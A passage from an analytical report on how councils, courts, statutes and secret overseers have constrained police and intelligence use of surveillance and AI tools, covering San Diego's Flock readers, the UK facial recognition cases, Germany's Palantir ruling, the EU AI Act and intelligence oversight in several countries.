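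An earlier draft by the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board had recommended approving the readers on condition that police made these improvements. The final version recommended that police stop using the readers until they had made them, which gave police a reason to act quickly that the draft had not. The council kept the readers on. Police agreed to accept or consider most of the recommendations, according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025), and the chief said they had already expanded auditing and tightened the rules on sharing data.

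In June 2026 the council passed a budget that kept the licence-plate readers, according to *Mayor Gloria to sign City Council-passed budget, despite reservations* (Gotta, 2026). The local ACLU sued the city in September. In October Stephen Whitburn, a councilman who had repeatedly voted for the readers, withdrew his support because immigrant families feared that federal agents could use them. On 21 October a committee voted to end the programme, but the full council still had to agree and the mayor could veto the decision, according to *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR* (Bowen, 2026). That evening *San Diego police will no longer use "other" as reason for searching* (Hargrove and Balc, 2026) reported that officers would have to give a specific reason for each search of the database.

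On 12 November the press reported that police had used Flock to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. Raul Campillo, another former supporter on the council, called for suspending the programme, and the mayor promised not to use his veto. The council president moved the annual review forward from December, and on 16 November the council voted 7–0 to end the programme. This account comes from *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a public radio report reposted by PANA, a refugee group that fought the cameras. By noon on 17 November every officer had lost access except two administrators who were winding the system down, according to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026).

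This is the clearest case so far of elected officials ending the use of a tool that police wanted to keep. It is harder to say how much credit the ordinance deserves. The officials who changed their votes did so because of immigration enforcement and a press story, not because of a fault police had disclosed in an annual report. Other cities were also dropping Flock, some by cancelling their contracts, which a council can do without a surveillance ordinance. Santa Cruz's council voted 6–1 to cancel its contract in January (Santa Cruz Local, 2026).

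The ordinance probably made two differences. The annual review gave opponents a set time to force a vote, so the programme could not simply run until the contract expired. The council also withdrew permission to use plate readers at all, whereas Santa Cruz ended one company's contract and could still hire another. San Diego's police would probably have to repeat the whole review to bring in another supplier.

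### What the need to ask deters

Police who have to justify a tool in public may decide not to request it, and counts of refusals leave out requests that were never made. Supporters therefore have a good reply to the charge that councils approve nearly everything. Restore the Fourth gives examples from Massachusetts. In Cambridge, the prospect of an ordinance ended a planned police partnership with Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company. In neighbouring Somerville, police withdrew requests for plate readers and for BriefCam's video analysis software after the council pushed back.

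Somerville was among the places Fidler had classed as inactive in 2020, so an early count can miss later effects. Oakland has had withdrawals too. The agenda for one meeting of the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission (2021) listed two, including a grant for cameras in Chinatown that the transport department had wanted.

Such cases exist, but they are few. Restore the Fourth campaigned for the Massachusetts laws, and the Oakland agenda does not give a reason for either withdrawal. The deterrent effect is probably strongest for tools that police don't want much. Police were eager to have plate readers and asked for them again after every setback.

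Approval requirements can also push police towards using equipment they don't own. San Francisco's police used private business cameras to watch Black Lives Matter protests without the approval the city's ordinance required. Activists later won a rule requiring police to seek approval before using the surveillance technology of certain business districts.

Local ordinances more often change how police use surveillance technology than prevent its use. Oakland's police had used Stingrays since 2006 but first described them in public in 2016, at the commission's second meeting. In the commission's first year, its volunteers drafted a policy requiring a warrant and a yearly report, and the council adopted the policy.

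### Volunteers against a backlog

The commission's volunteers could not keep that up. The Oaklandside reported that the commission had no lawyer or investigator of its own, and that the one city official who helped it had other duties too. Reem Suleiman, a member, said that "none of us have the bandwidth to investigate". Hofer, who had advised other cities on copying Oakland's model, had come to doubt that it could work without an inspector general with access to police data. Two of the nine seats were vacant in November 2025, and two more members resigned that month.

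San Diego's 2022 ordinance gave departments a year to get every existing tool approved. The city listed more than 300, so the board would have had to review nearly six a week, an unworkable pace. By July 2023 none had completed the process, according to Wray (2023), in *San Diego extends deadline for surveillance technology review by three years*, and the council moved the deadline to 2026. The mayor fairly objected that the definition of surveillance technology was too broad, since the list included Google Maps and newsletter software.

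The delay still let police keep using unreviewed tools, which the ACLU's 180-day rule is meant to prevent. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board (2026) issued the first version of its guide to complying with the ordinance in March 2026, three and a half years after the law passed. A month later, the board divided the police's 54 technologies into two reports, one for plate readers and one for the other 53 (San Diego Privacy Advisory Board, *Minutes of Special Meeting*, 2026). This was a sensible use of scarce time, but it leaves little attention for any one of the 53.

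Paid staff would help, and Seattle's three suggest that a city can start with only a few. But staff cannot check what a supplier conceals. According to a commission packet from the City of Berkeley (2026), police in Mountain View, California, discovered that their camera supplier, Flock, had switched on a nationwide access setting without telling them, and that a statewide search feature had been active on 29 of their 30 cameras. More than 250 agencies had made about 600,000 unauthorised searches. The police chief shut the cameras down three weeks before the council cancelled the contract.

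### Emergencies, task forces and software

Most ordinances let police use an unapproved tool in an emergency, and the scope of that exception depends largely on who defines an emergency and how. San Francisco limits it to imminent danger of death or serious injury. San Diego also includes property damage, which police could cite at almost any large protest. Detroit's 2021 ordinance lets police define an emergency and moves approval into closed session. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* therefore calls the council's power to refuse "documented-but-bypassable".

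San Diego's police also obtained an exemption for city employees working with federal agencies such as the FBI, according to Gizmodo's *San Diego Citizens Wrest Control of Surveillance Tech Away From Police*. Federal agencies would be reluctant to let a city council decide what equipment a joint terrorism investigation may use, and that objection has some merit. But in 2026 San Diegans most feared federal use of local surveillance, and an officer on a federal task force is a likely route for it. In January 2024 the council also exempted police databases, including a regional network that US Customs and Border Protection can search.

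A less noticed exemption matters more for AI. KPBS's *San Diego exempts police databases, security cameras from surveillance transparency law* (2024) reports that Campillo added an amendment to the same package exempting software police use to analyse data from sources the council has already approved or exempted. Sean Elo-Rivera, then council president, objected to exempting "software that supercharges the technology that has been approved". Software that lets police search footage by face or clothing makes a camera a very different tool from one that only records. Under this exemption, police could add such software without a council vote.

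## The case for limits set by courts and statutes

A council can write exemptions into its own surveillance ordinance, as San Diego's did for software and police databases. People who prefer courts and national statutes want limits that the police and the politicians who work with them cannot loosen so easily.

The main argument for legal limits is that only law binds a police force that disagrees with its critics. The Met attacked the academics who criticised its early facial recognition trials. Forces may reject an ICO auditor's recommendations, and chief constables decide for themselves how to respond to an inspector's report, but they must all obey a court judgment. A legislature can also forbid a use outright, whatever safeguards police offer. Several American cities have banned police use of facial recognition, and Detroit's police accepted limits on it to settle a lawsuit over a wrongful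 arrest.

The argument holds only if the government obeys its courts. In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated the rights of Nikolay Glukhin, whom Moscow police had traced with facial recognition after his one-man protest on the metro. Russia had left the court's system the year before, and Moscow kept its cameras after the ruling.

### Who and where: the South Wales ruling

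Ed Bridges walked past South Wales Police's live facial recognition cameras on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017, and again at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. Nobody stopped him either time. He sued with Liberty's support, lost in the High Court, and won on appeal in August 2020.

His main argument rested on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The state may interfere with that right only "in accordance with the law". Judges read this phrase to mean that people must be able to find the rules and foresee roughly how officials will apply them. The rules must also not leave officials so much discretion that the result depends on the will of whoever is in charge. More intrusive powers require more precise rules.

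In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal placed live facial recognition somewhere between ordinary police photographs, which need few special rules, and stored DNA, which needs many. The technology is new and processes sensitive data automatically, and nearly everyone it scans is of no interest to the police.

South Wales Police's rules were too loose for a power like live facial recognition. Its watchlists could include suspects, people wanted on a warrant, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The last category could cover anyone who interested the police. The force had no rule about where the cameras could go, and its documents said only that it had used them at events of every type, from sports matches to indoor arenas.

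Under the ruling, a force's own published policy could be enough, without an act of Parliament. The judges declined to design such a policy, but they gave the example that a rule on location might require reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist would be there. Essex Police's current policy uses almost the same test.

Bridges also won on two narrower points (Tomlinson, 2020, *Use of automatic facial recognition technology unlawful*). The force's data protection impact assessment was inadequate, and the force had not met its legal duty to consider the effect on different groups. That duty later helped push Essex to test its software.

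He lost his argument that scanning crowds was disproportionate, meaning that the benefit did not justify the intrusion. The court thought the effect on him was negligible because the software compared his face with the list and deleted the data almost at once. His lawyers asked the judges to also count the effect on everyone else who had walked past. The judges replied that a very slight impact "cannot become weightier simply because other people were also affected".

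That reasoning works against opponents of the technology, because they largely fear its use at scale. One scan does little harm to anybody, but life in a city changes when police can check every passer-by. Bridges had complained about two particular deployments, but the judges accepted that in a challenge to a general policy it may be right to weigh the effect on everyone.

### The Met rewrites its policy

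South Wales Police stopped its live deployments after the ruling but had resumed them in Cardiff by 2022. That year the College of Policing, which sets professional standards for forces in England and Wales, issued national guidance on watchlists and locations.

The Met had not been a party to the case. Until September 2024 its rules still allowed it to put people at "risk of harm", "victims" and "associates" of others on the watchlist, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight*. A judgment against one force therefore did not automatically correct the rules of another, even the force that used the technology most.

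On 23 February 2024 the Met's facial recognition cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly injuring Thompson. Officers doubted the match but questioned him anyway, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, began a legal challenge on 24 May. The Met replied in June that it was reviewing its policy, admitted that parts of the old one were unclear, and published a new one on 11 September. It later paid Thompson a settlement.

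Big Brother Watch credits the lawsuit with the new policy. This is less certain because the Met decided on the review on 14 March, ten weeks before the claim. Thompson's stop, under three weeks before that decision, may have prompted the review. The threat of a lawsuit may have done so too, since lawyers usually write to the other side before they sue. The claim probably influenced the contents of the new policy more than the decision to have one.

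The 2024 policy allows live facial recognition in three cases:

- Hotspots, which are small areas with high or fast-rising crime, or places where missing people are likely to be.
- Protective security, which covers critical infrastructure and public events where police have intelligence of a threat. The Met used it at Heathrow Airport and the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025.
- Specific intelligence that a person who qualifies for the watchlist is likely to be at a particular place.

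Each case has its own rules on who can go on the watchlist. Victims can still be included, but only victims of serious crime whom the police have specific reason to expect at that location. For every deployment, an authorising officer must consider whether a less intrusive method would work and then find the deployment proportionate.

Thompson and Carlo amended their claim to challenge the new policy, but Holgate and Farbey (2026) dismissed the claim in April 2026 in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. The judges held that the rules on why, who and where were "interlocking" and together prevented arbitrary decisions, which in law means decisions made on a whim. They noted that the claimants had not named any specific missing safeguard.

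### How much of London is a hotspot?

The most contested rule covered crime hotspots. A hotspot is an area 300 to 500 metres across where either the crime rate or its rate of increase is in the top quarter for the local police command. Cameras may also be placed on access routes within about 300 metres.

Martin Utley, a professor of operational research whom the claimants hired, estimated that 47% of London could count as a hotspot, or 85% with access routes included. He later looked only at roads and paths, and got 62%. The Met answered that hotspots cover 25% of London, and that police could physically put a camera in only 7.6%.

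Much of this disagreement arises because the policy covers areas with the most crime or the fastest-rising crime. If these are the same areas, a quarter of London qualifies, and if they do not overlap at all, half does. Utley's 47% is close to the top of that range and the Met's 25% is at the bottom. According to the Met's witness, the force's scoring method ranks areas by the number, harm and frequency of past crimes and leaves out the rate of increase. The Met's figure therefore reflects how it applies the policy now, while Utley's reflects how much of London the wording would allow it to cover.

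The 7.6% is a share of all land, including back gardens and the Thames. To judge how likely they are to meet a camera, people would need the share of streets. Based on the Met's own figure for hotspots, that share is probably about a quarter, before adding the access routes.

The definition of a hotspot is also relative. Each command has a top quarter however little crime there is, so hotspots would cover the same share of London if crime halved. The claimants did not challenge the choice of a quarter, and the judges refused to admit Utley's reports. In their view, the size of the area did not show whether officers chose locations arbitrarily. That reasoning is sound, since a clear rule can cover a large area, but it also means that this test would not stop a force that wrote down, clearly and in advance, that it would scan nearly everywhere.

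### Questions the judges left open

Holgate and Farbey said they were not concerned with the merits of the technology. They did not decide whether the policy was disproportionate because the claimants had not argued that it was. They had also not been asked whether listing people with no link to a location was effective policing, which they called "another question". The claimants did not rely on the public sector equality duty, and their lawyer only "faintly asserted" that the cameras might discriminate by race.

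William Page, a law lecturer writing for the legal blog Inforrm, called the racial point a missed opportunity. He also noted that the court had declined to consider permanent cameras like those in Croydon, an issue it called speculation.

The claimants raised the possible reuse of watchlists. In 2023 and 2024 the Met's lists held roughly 10,000 to 17,000 names, and some were exactly the same size, which the judges agreed was hard to explain as coincidence. They reached no conclusion about reuse because the claim challenged only the policy's wording, not how police applied it.

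The judges' reasoning is weakest where they accepted that people suspected of serious crimes or wanted by the courts could be on any hotspot's list, even without any connection to the place. They said adding such names brought "no more or less intrusion on the human rights of innocent people". But a longer list brings more false alerts, as a National Physical Laboratory test cited in the same judgment found for the Met's own software. In practice the effect has lately been small. The Met raised its match threshold from 0.6 to 0.64 in July 2024, and recorded only 12 false alerts between January and early October 2025. A force with the same long list and a lower threshold would have more false alerts, and the court's reasoning would apply equally to it.

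Thompson has said he wants to appeal, and on 30 April Big Brother Watch was asking for donations towards the appeal in *Facial recognition fight is NOT over* (2026). An appeal would normally keep to the points argued in the lower court, so even a win would be about foreseeability. A ruling on whether the scanning is proportionate would probably need a new claimant and a new case.

### Did the lawsuits limit anything?

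Under the rules, police can no longer put anyone they like on a watchlist or park a camera van anywhere without a published reason.

The Met's watchlists for facial recognition deployments have not shrunk since the new policy. Its lists from early 2026 were nearly identical, which suggests that its local rules do little to shape them. South Wales Police, which lost in court in 2020, had limited its watchlists to 2,000 images under its old procedure, but only because its software contract set that limit.

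The Met is also scanning more faces, with 4.2 million scanned in 2025 according to Big Brother Watch. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the fixed cameras the force announced in June should reach the West End and Soho by the end of the year. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) lists Oxford Street as the site of permanent cameras planned for December. In November, for a six-month trial, the force gave 100 officers phones that can identify people by their faces, according to the campaign group Privacy International (2026). The policy that the High Court upheld covers dedicated live camera systems, so it would not govern the phones.

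Police therefore arguably learned from litigation how to write a lawful policy. *AI and Policing*, a legal commentary on the ruling from the information law blog Panopticon, concluded that a public body's processes are easiest to defend when its policies are detailed and careful.

The litigation still has some value. English courts generally hold public bodies to their published policies unless there is a good reason to depart from them. The Met's policy ties part of each hotspot watchlist to the offences and suspects of that area, so a claimant who could prove that the force used one list for the whole city would have a much better case than Thompson and Carlo did. The lawsuit also made the Met put its hotspot map, thresholds and error counts into evidence. On the scale set out earlier, the lawsuit achieved disclosure and was only partly responsible for a change of practice after London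 Bridge.

The main weakness of litigation is that a judge answers only the question the claimant asks. In Bridges, the claimant asked whether the rules were clear, and the police then clarified them. Parliament could address other questions without waiting for a claimant. The British government's planned law would address some of these, although its test for where cameras may go is looser than the example the Court of Appeal gave.

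### Germany's court sets a threshold

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has shown that judges can rule on the substance too. Its judgment of 16 February 2023 concerned laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg on police software that links separate databases and analyses them together. Police in Hesse had used such a system, hessenDATA, since 2017. It runs on software from the American company Palantir, and officers used it thousands of times a year. Hamburg had not yet used its law. The Society for Civil Rights, a German organisation that brings test cases, supported the people who challenged both laws.

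The court held that combining data can require its own justification, even when police already hold all of the data lawfully, because the result can be something new, close to a full profile of a person. The justification required depends on how serious the intrusion is, which increases with the amount and sensitivity of the data and the sophistication of the method. Self-learning systems and searches that start without a particular suspect are among the most serious intrusions. For a serious intrusion, police must have concrete signs of a developing danger to something as important as life, limb or liberty. A legislature that wants a lower threshold must limit the data and methods police may use.

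Hesse's law met neither condition. It allowed almost unlimited analysis to prevent a long list of crimes, without requiring any concrete danger. The court struck down Hamburg's law at once and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its law, which could be used until then only under strict conditions.

If an English court were asked about London's cameras in the same way, it would have to decide how serious an offence must be to justify scanning a crowd, and shoplifting would probably not be serious enough.

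The German state of Hesse passed an amended law in July 2023 and kept the software. North Rhine-Westphalia went on using its own Palantir system, and Bavaria changed its police law in 2024 to allow one. Baden-Württemberg's police signed a contract with Palantir before state law allowed them to use its software, and the state parliament passed a law allowing it in November 2025. The Society for Civil Rights challenged Bavaria's law in the Constitutional Court in July 2025, arguing that it ignored the limits the court set in 2023.

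The ruling changed the conditions under which police may run an analysis, but it did not stop the software from spreading. It may even have made buying the software easier to defend, because it set out what a valid law would look like. But a German force now has to point to a danger before it runs its broadest searches, which no force in England has to do.

### What the EU AI Act forbids

The EU went further than either court. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, prohibits some police uses of AI. These prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025 but do not bind British police forces.

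One of them, on predictive policing, bans the use of an AI system to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment rests solely on profiling them or on their personality traits. Systems that support a human assessment remain legal if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

The ban's scope depends on the word "solely". A program that scored teenagers on their school records and housing, and sent officers to those with the highest scores, would break the rule. If an officer first checked each name against recent arrests, the force could argue that the score was only one factor. Bristol's old risk models would have been a good test of the ban's scope. Software that predicts where crime will happen is generally outside the ban, because it does not assess a particular person.

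The Act also bans scraping face images from the internet or camera footage indiscriminately to build recognition databases, as Clearview AI did.

Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, with a few exceptions. This rule differs sharply from the policy that the High Court upheld.

| | Met policy, 2024 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whom police may look for | Suspects in many types of offence, including theft, criminal damage and immigration offences; people wanted by the courts; missing people | Missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; people who pose an imminent threat to life or a terrorist threat; suspects in 16 listed types of serious crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
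| Where | Hotspots, protected sites and events, places named in intelligence | Only where strictly necessary to find a specific person, with limits on time and area |
| Who approves each use | An officer of the force | A judge or an independent authority whose decision is binding |
| In an emergency | Officers may skip advance public notice | Police may start at once but must apply for approval within 24 hours |

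A country that wants to use the exceptions must first pass its own law, which may set stricter limits. Until it does, its police may not use live recognition in public places. Sweden's government put forward a draft law in 2025.

The rules in the bottom two rows in effect require someone outside the police to approve each deployment in advance, a power none of the British bodies has. The drawback for a police chief is that looking for most of the people arrested in Croydon would not have justified a scan under these rules, though the Met would say that some of them were dangerous.

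### Searches after the event

The Act has looser rules for retrospective searches. It classes them as high-risk, so the police must document each use and limit it to what is strictly necessary for a specific offence. They may not use the software in an untargeted way, or take a decision with legal consequences for someone based on a match alone. To search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they need approval from a court or an administrative authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours.

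The Act makes an exception for the first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. This would cover a detective trying to identify an unknown burglar from a still. Identifying an unknown suspect is the most common reason to run a search, so most searches by British police would need no outside approval even if the Act applied to them.

Another rule would require two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This would address the careless checking that HMICFRS found in England and Wales, but countries can exempt their police from the rule if they consider it disproportionate.

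These high-risk rules also take effect later than the bans. The Act set them to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest. Public authorities that already have a high-risk system get until August 2030 to make it comply, unless they change it significantly first.

### Prague, Budapest and who enforces the Act

The clearest sign that the Act can stop police from using a system comes from Prague. Czech police had run facial recognition cameras at the city's airport since 2018 and switched them off in August 2025, when the country had no national law permitting them. Campaigners credited the Act. The country's data protection authority had also been investigating the system, so the Act may not be the only cause, but police gave up the cameras only after the law had changed.

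By contrast, Hungary's parliament in March 2025 banned events such as Budapest Pride and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Attending is a minor offence with a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and it is not on the Act's list of serious crimes. Hungary would argue that the search is retrospective because its police take pictures first and send them for matching later. The Act partly addresses this argument, since its definition of "real-time" includes short delays meant to get around the rule. A search days afterwards would probably fall under the high-risk rules, which did not yet apply.

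Well over 100,000 people marched in June 2025 despite the ban, and the police announced that they would not fine participants. The size of the crowd is a likelier reason for that decision than pressure from the European Commission. Campaign groups asked the Commission to act against the law, and it said it was examining the matter, but it had opened no infringement case over the facial recognition rules by the end of 2025. A prohibition that depends on the Commission suing a member state can take years to change what police do.

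National authorities handle everyday enforcement. For police uses, each country must appoint either its data protection authority or an equally independent body, so in many countries the new powers will go to offices like the Garante and the CNIL. Fines for a prohibited use can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide turnover. Each country decides whether its authority may fine public bodies.

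The EU AI Act exempts any system that a state uses exclusively for national security, whichever organisation operates it. If police use such a system to solve an ordinary crime, the Act applies to that use. Outsiders have difficulty checking which purpose a system is serving, especially in countries such as France, where the domestic intelligence agency also has police powers. There, the stated purpose of an operation can determine whether a judge sees the request.

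## Oversight of AI in the security services

Laws on AI and data tend to be weaker on national security. The EU AI Act excludes it, and British security agencies can be exempt from parts of data protection, human rights and equality law, according to Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*. The agencies answer instead to overseers with security clearance, who have access to far more information than an ICO auditor but publish much less.

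### The case for overseers who work in secret

A surveillance ordinance requires police to describe a tool in public before they buy it. Intelligence agencies can't do the same, because suspects could use the description to avoid detection. If GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, explained how it picks suspects out of internet traffic, they would change their habits and the method would stop working. Supporters of secret oversight conclude that a few trusted outsiders must have access to everything and oversee the agencies on the public's behalf.

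They also think agencies will tell a cleared judge things they would never say in open court. Sir Brian Leveson, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, wrote in IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) that he saw "a healthy culture of self-reporting" of errors. (IPCO is his office.)

A cleared overseer can also return to the same subject every year, whereas the judges in the Bridges case answered one claimant's questions once. Canada's Intelligence Commissioner, the retired judge Simon Noël, made 33 remarks in his 14 decisions of 2025 and checked what the agencies had done about earlier ones. The Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's signals intelligence agency, used to tell its minister that it "may" collect information about Canadians by accident, but after his remarks it says that it "will", according to the Office of the Intelligence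 Commissioner's *2025 Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2026).

On paper, these rules are stricter than any that govern British police cameras. MI5, the domestic security service, needs approval from a minister and a judge to tap one phone, while the Metropolitan Police can scan thousands of faces with approval from one of its own officers.

### Britain's double lock

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an agency needs a warrant from a minister to intercept communications, hack a device or keep a bulk personal dataset, which is a large file mostly about people of no interest to the agency. The minister decides whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, then reviews that decision using the principles a court would apply, and the warrant takes effect only if the commissioner approves it. In an emergency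 the agency can start before this review, but the commissioner must decide within three working days.

IPCO inspects afterwards. It carried out 393 inspections in 2024, of which 36 were at the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence.

Judicial commissioners refused 13 applications that year. The 363,656 warrants and authorisations issued are a poor comparison, because most were police requests for phone and internet records, which judges rarely see. The commissioners also went back to applicants with questions in 93 cases, and some of those applicants revised their requests. The low number of refusals could mean that commissioners are lenient or that agencies have learned what strict commissioners will accept.

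The office's budget is a weak point in its independence because it comes from the Home Secretary, who signs MI5's warrants. For 2025–26 the office received £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before, to oversee more than 600 public bodies. Leveson warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has also criticised the "long-standing inadequacy" of its own resources and remit, though it welcomed the first signs of action (ISC, 2025).

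### The Dutch split between before and after

In the Netherlands, separate bodies check approvals and investigate operations. Under a 2017 law, a minister approves an operation and a three-member board, the TIB, then makes a binding ruling on whether the approval is lawful. Another committee, the CTIVD, investigates what the services did and handles complaints. The law comes closer to regulating AI than the British law does, because it requires permission for automated analysis of intercepted metadata (who contacted whom, and when) if the aim is to identify people.

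In 2022, after a complaint by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, the CTIVD ordered the two Dutch services to destroy five bulk datasets that they had kept past the legal limit. The datasets mostly concerned people who were not under suspicion.

By then the services were complaining that the rules were too slow and rigid for pursuing state-backed hackers. Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical expert, resigned that year in protest at the government's plan to relax them. A four-year temporary law took effect in July 2024. For investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes, it moved some checks from the TIB's prior approval to the CTIVD's supervision of live operations, and it let ministers appeal against both bodies' decisions to the country's highest administrative court. It also let ministers extend the storage of bulk datasets a year at a time, with outside approval.

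The law loosened some controls, but it also gave the CTIVD the power to halt operations covered by the new supervision. Someone watching a hacking operation unfold may well learn more than someone reading the plan. As with Europol, however, an overseer enforced a time limit on storage and the legislature then relaxed it.

### Four American overseers

The United States divides the work among four institutions:

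- Inspectors general work inside the agencies, with wide access to records, and report to Congress as well as to the agency's head.
- Congressional intelligence committees hear secrets in closed session and influence budgets.
- The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, made up of federal judges, approves surveillance inside the country. For Section 702, the power to collect foreigners' communications through American companies, it approves the rules for choosing targets and searching the results each year, but not the individual targets.
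- The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five members, reviews counter-terrorism programmes and publishes what it can.

The Board was the most public of the four and held a forum on AI in counter-terrorism in July 2024. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one member and no quorum, so it could no longer open investigations or issue reports as a board. Staff could still publish under their own name, as they did that May on facial recognition at airports.

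Two of the dismissed members sued. A district judge ruled for them, but the appeals court put the ruling on hold. In November 2026, James (2026) was still urging the court to protect the Board and warned that the case could affect other agencies, in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. The members' argument is difficult because the statute that created the Board does not mention removal, so they have to show that protection is implied. The Supreme Court has also ended removal protections at independent agencies in Trump v. Slaughter, according to Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026).

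Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general that January. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate them.

Congress has more leverage, because Section 702 expires unless lawmakers vote to renew it. In June 2026, Senate Democrats warned that Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, to head the national intelligence office would make an extension harder to pass (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte appointment threatens fragile spy powers deal*). The expiry date forces a debate, but the vote concerns the whole power, so it is a poor way to deal with one badly designed search tool.

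### Where a warrant stops

A warrant mainly authorises an agency to obtain or hold data. With AI, much of the harm comes later, when software searches or ranks what the agency already has.

Searches of very different scale can happen under the same lawful warrant. If a warrant gives an agency the records of ten million accounts, an analyst who looks up one suspect's contacts may see a few hundred people, while a model that scores every account by its resemblance to known plotters examines all ten million. If the model wrongly flags one account in 10,000, it produces about 1,000 false suspects. If there are 50 real plotters in the data and the model finds them all, only about one flag in 21 is right.

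British law partly covers this stage. Staff may examine material from bulk interception only for "operational purposes" listed in the warrant, so the list should limit what an analyst or a model can look for. But IPCO found in 2024 that the agencies relied on the full range of purposes in the vast majority of their bulk warrants, and that nobody had ever applied to modify one. It was still discussing a more specific list with the government. Such a broad limit can't do much to restrict a ranking model. The agencies' best defence is that they need room to respond to sudden crises, which IPCO accepts as a possible explanation.

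American law has approached the problem through rules on queries, which are searches of data already collected. In a ruling made public in January 2025, a federal judge in New York held that searching Section 702 data for an American's communications generally requires a separate warrant. But it can be hard to decide what counts as a search. In 2025, the Justice Department's inspector general described an FBI filter that let staff pick out communications by participant without recording a query. A model that ranks messages before anyone types a name also raises the question of whether a search has taken place.

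Two further features of AI fit badly with warrants. An agency can delete a dataset when its permission runs out, but this does not remove what a model has already learned from the data. An agency can also now query data that it never holds. The UK's Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 created a warrant, subject to the double lock, for access to third-party datasets. IPCO pointed out that the agencies may know little about what such a dataset contains. Auditing their access may also be technically impossible, or unwise because a log on the third party's computer would show whom the agency was looking for.

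### What the overseers have reported on AI

In March 2025, IPCO defined its interest in AI, which is mainly in whether AI lets an authority investigate more people and how it changes the intrusion on suspects and bystanders (IPCO, 2025). The definition covers AI features in ordinary office software as well as purpose-built tools. Inspectors now use the definition to find out what authorities are doing.

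That was a sensible start, but it mostly gathered information. The AI chapter of the 2024 annual report does not name any system or report any fault. When ministers laid the report before Parliament in December 2025, they described it as positive about the use of the powers (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

Leveson can call on a Technology Advisory Panel of six experts, chaired by the computer scientist Dame Muffy Calder. She told Computer Weekly, in *Watching the watchers*, that the panel's work is all about "trust". Panel members joined inspections at MI5, GCHQ and the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) in 2024. The panel also wrote IPCO's *AI Assessment Framework*, a set of questions for each stage of a model's life, from the first idea to the use of its results. The questions help a judge or an official decide whether a model is the right tool for a job, but they are not the legal test of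 proportionality. IPCO states that the panel's advice cannot constrain a judicial commissioner's decision.

IPCO's report on 2025, published in October 2026, found that GCHQ had wrongly linked innocent people to terrorism through target discovery, which means identifying previously unknown people of interest, typically from communications data. Officers stopped five of them at ports or airports, detained them, downloaded data from their devices and took their biometrics. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) attributes the errors to an unnamed internet application whose unusual way of working made GCHQ's method unreliable.

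IPCO concluded that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem and had acted to limit the effects as soon as it knew. GCHQ's spokesperson declined to comment. Nothing published shows whether AI was involved, but an AI ranking tool could make this kind of error on a larger scale. The agency could have collected the data lawfully, and its mistake was in what it inferred from the data. A judge approving a warrant would have had no reason to ask about that inference.

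Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), which reviews all the country's security agencies after the event, has been more critical of new technology. In October 2025 it reported that the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) lacked adequate policies for a confidential collection technology, described a novel capability as an extension of existing know-how, and used it before meeting all the regulatory requirements, according to Bronskill (2025). It warned that CSIS would remain at risk of breaking the law until it gave managing data the same priority as collecting it. CSIS accepted some of the findings and agreed it needed "robust mechanisms" for reviewing technology, but rejected the finding that the tool significantly expanded its ability to collect data, as The Canadian Press reported. The published version removes every detail of the technology, so it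 is unclear whether it is AI.

On 27 October 2025, NSIRA opened a review of how departments define, use and govern AI, which may include independent inspections of technical systems (*Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). CSIS was planning to test AI for transcription and translation early in 2026, according to CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026). NSIRA's review is meant to provide a baseline for later ones, so judgments on particular systems will probably take longer.

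NSIRA's recommendations are not binding, but it can use technical inspections as well as paperwork to check whether they were followed. Its *Annual Review of Select Canadian Security Intelligence Service Activities, 2024* describes an inspection that confirmed CSIS had deleted certain datasets as NSIRA had recommended.

### A refusal in Ottawa

In Canada, the Intelligence Commissioner has binding power, because certain ministerial authorisations need the commissioner's approval before they take effect. CSIS may commit some acts that would otherwise be crimes, such as those an undercover source needs to commit to keep a group's trust, but only within classes of acts that the minister defines and the commissioner approves. In 2025 the commissioner, Noël, refused one part of one authorisation. He approved the eight existing classes but rejected a ninth that the minister had proposed, because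 the minister hadn't explained how the acts would stay within the law's absolute limits, such as the ban on causing bodily harm. The minister also hadn't considered the effect on institutions such as universities and the press.

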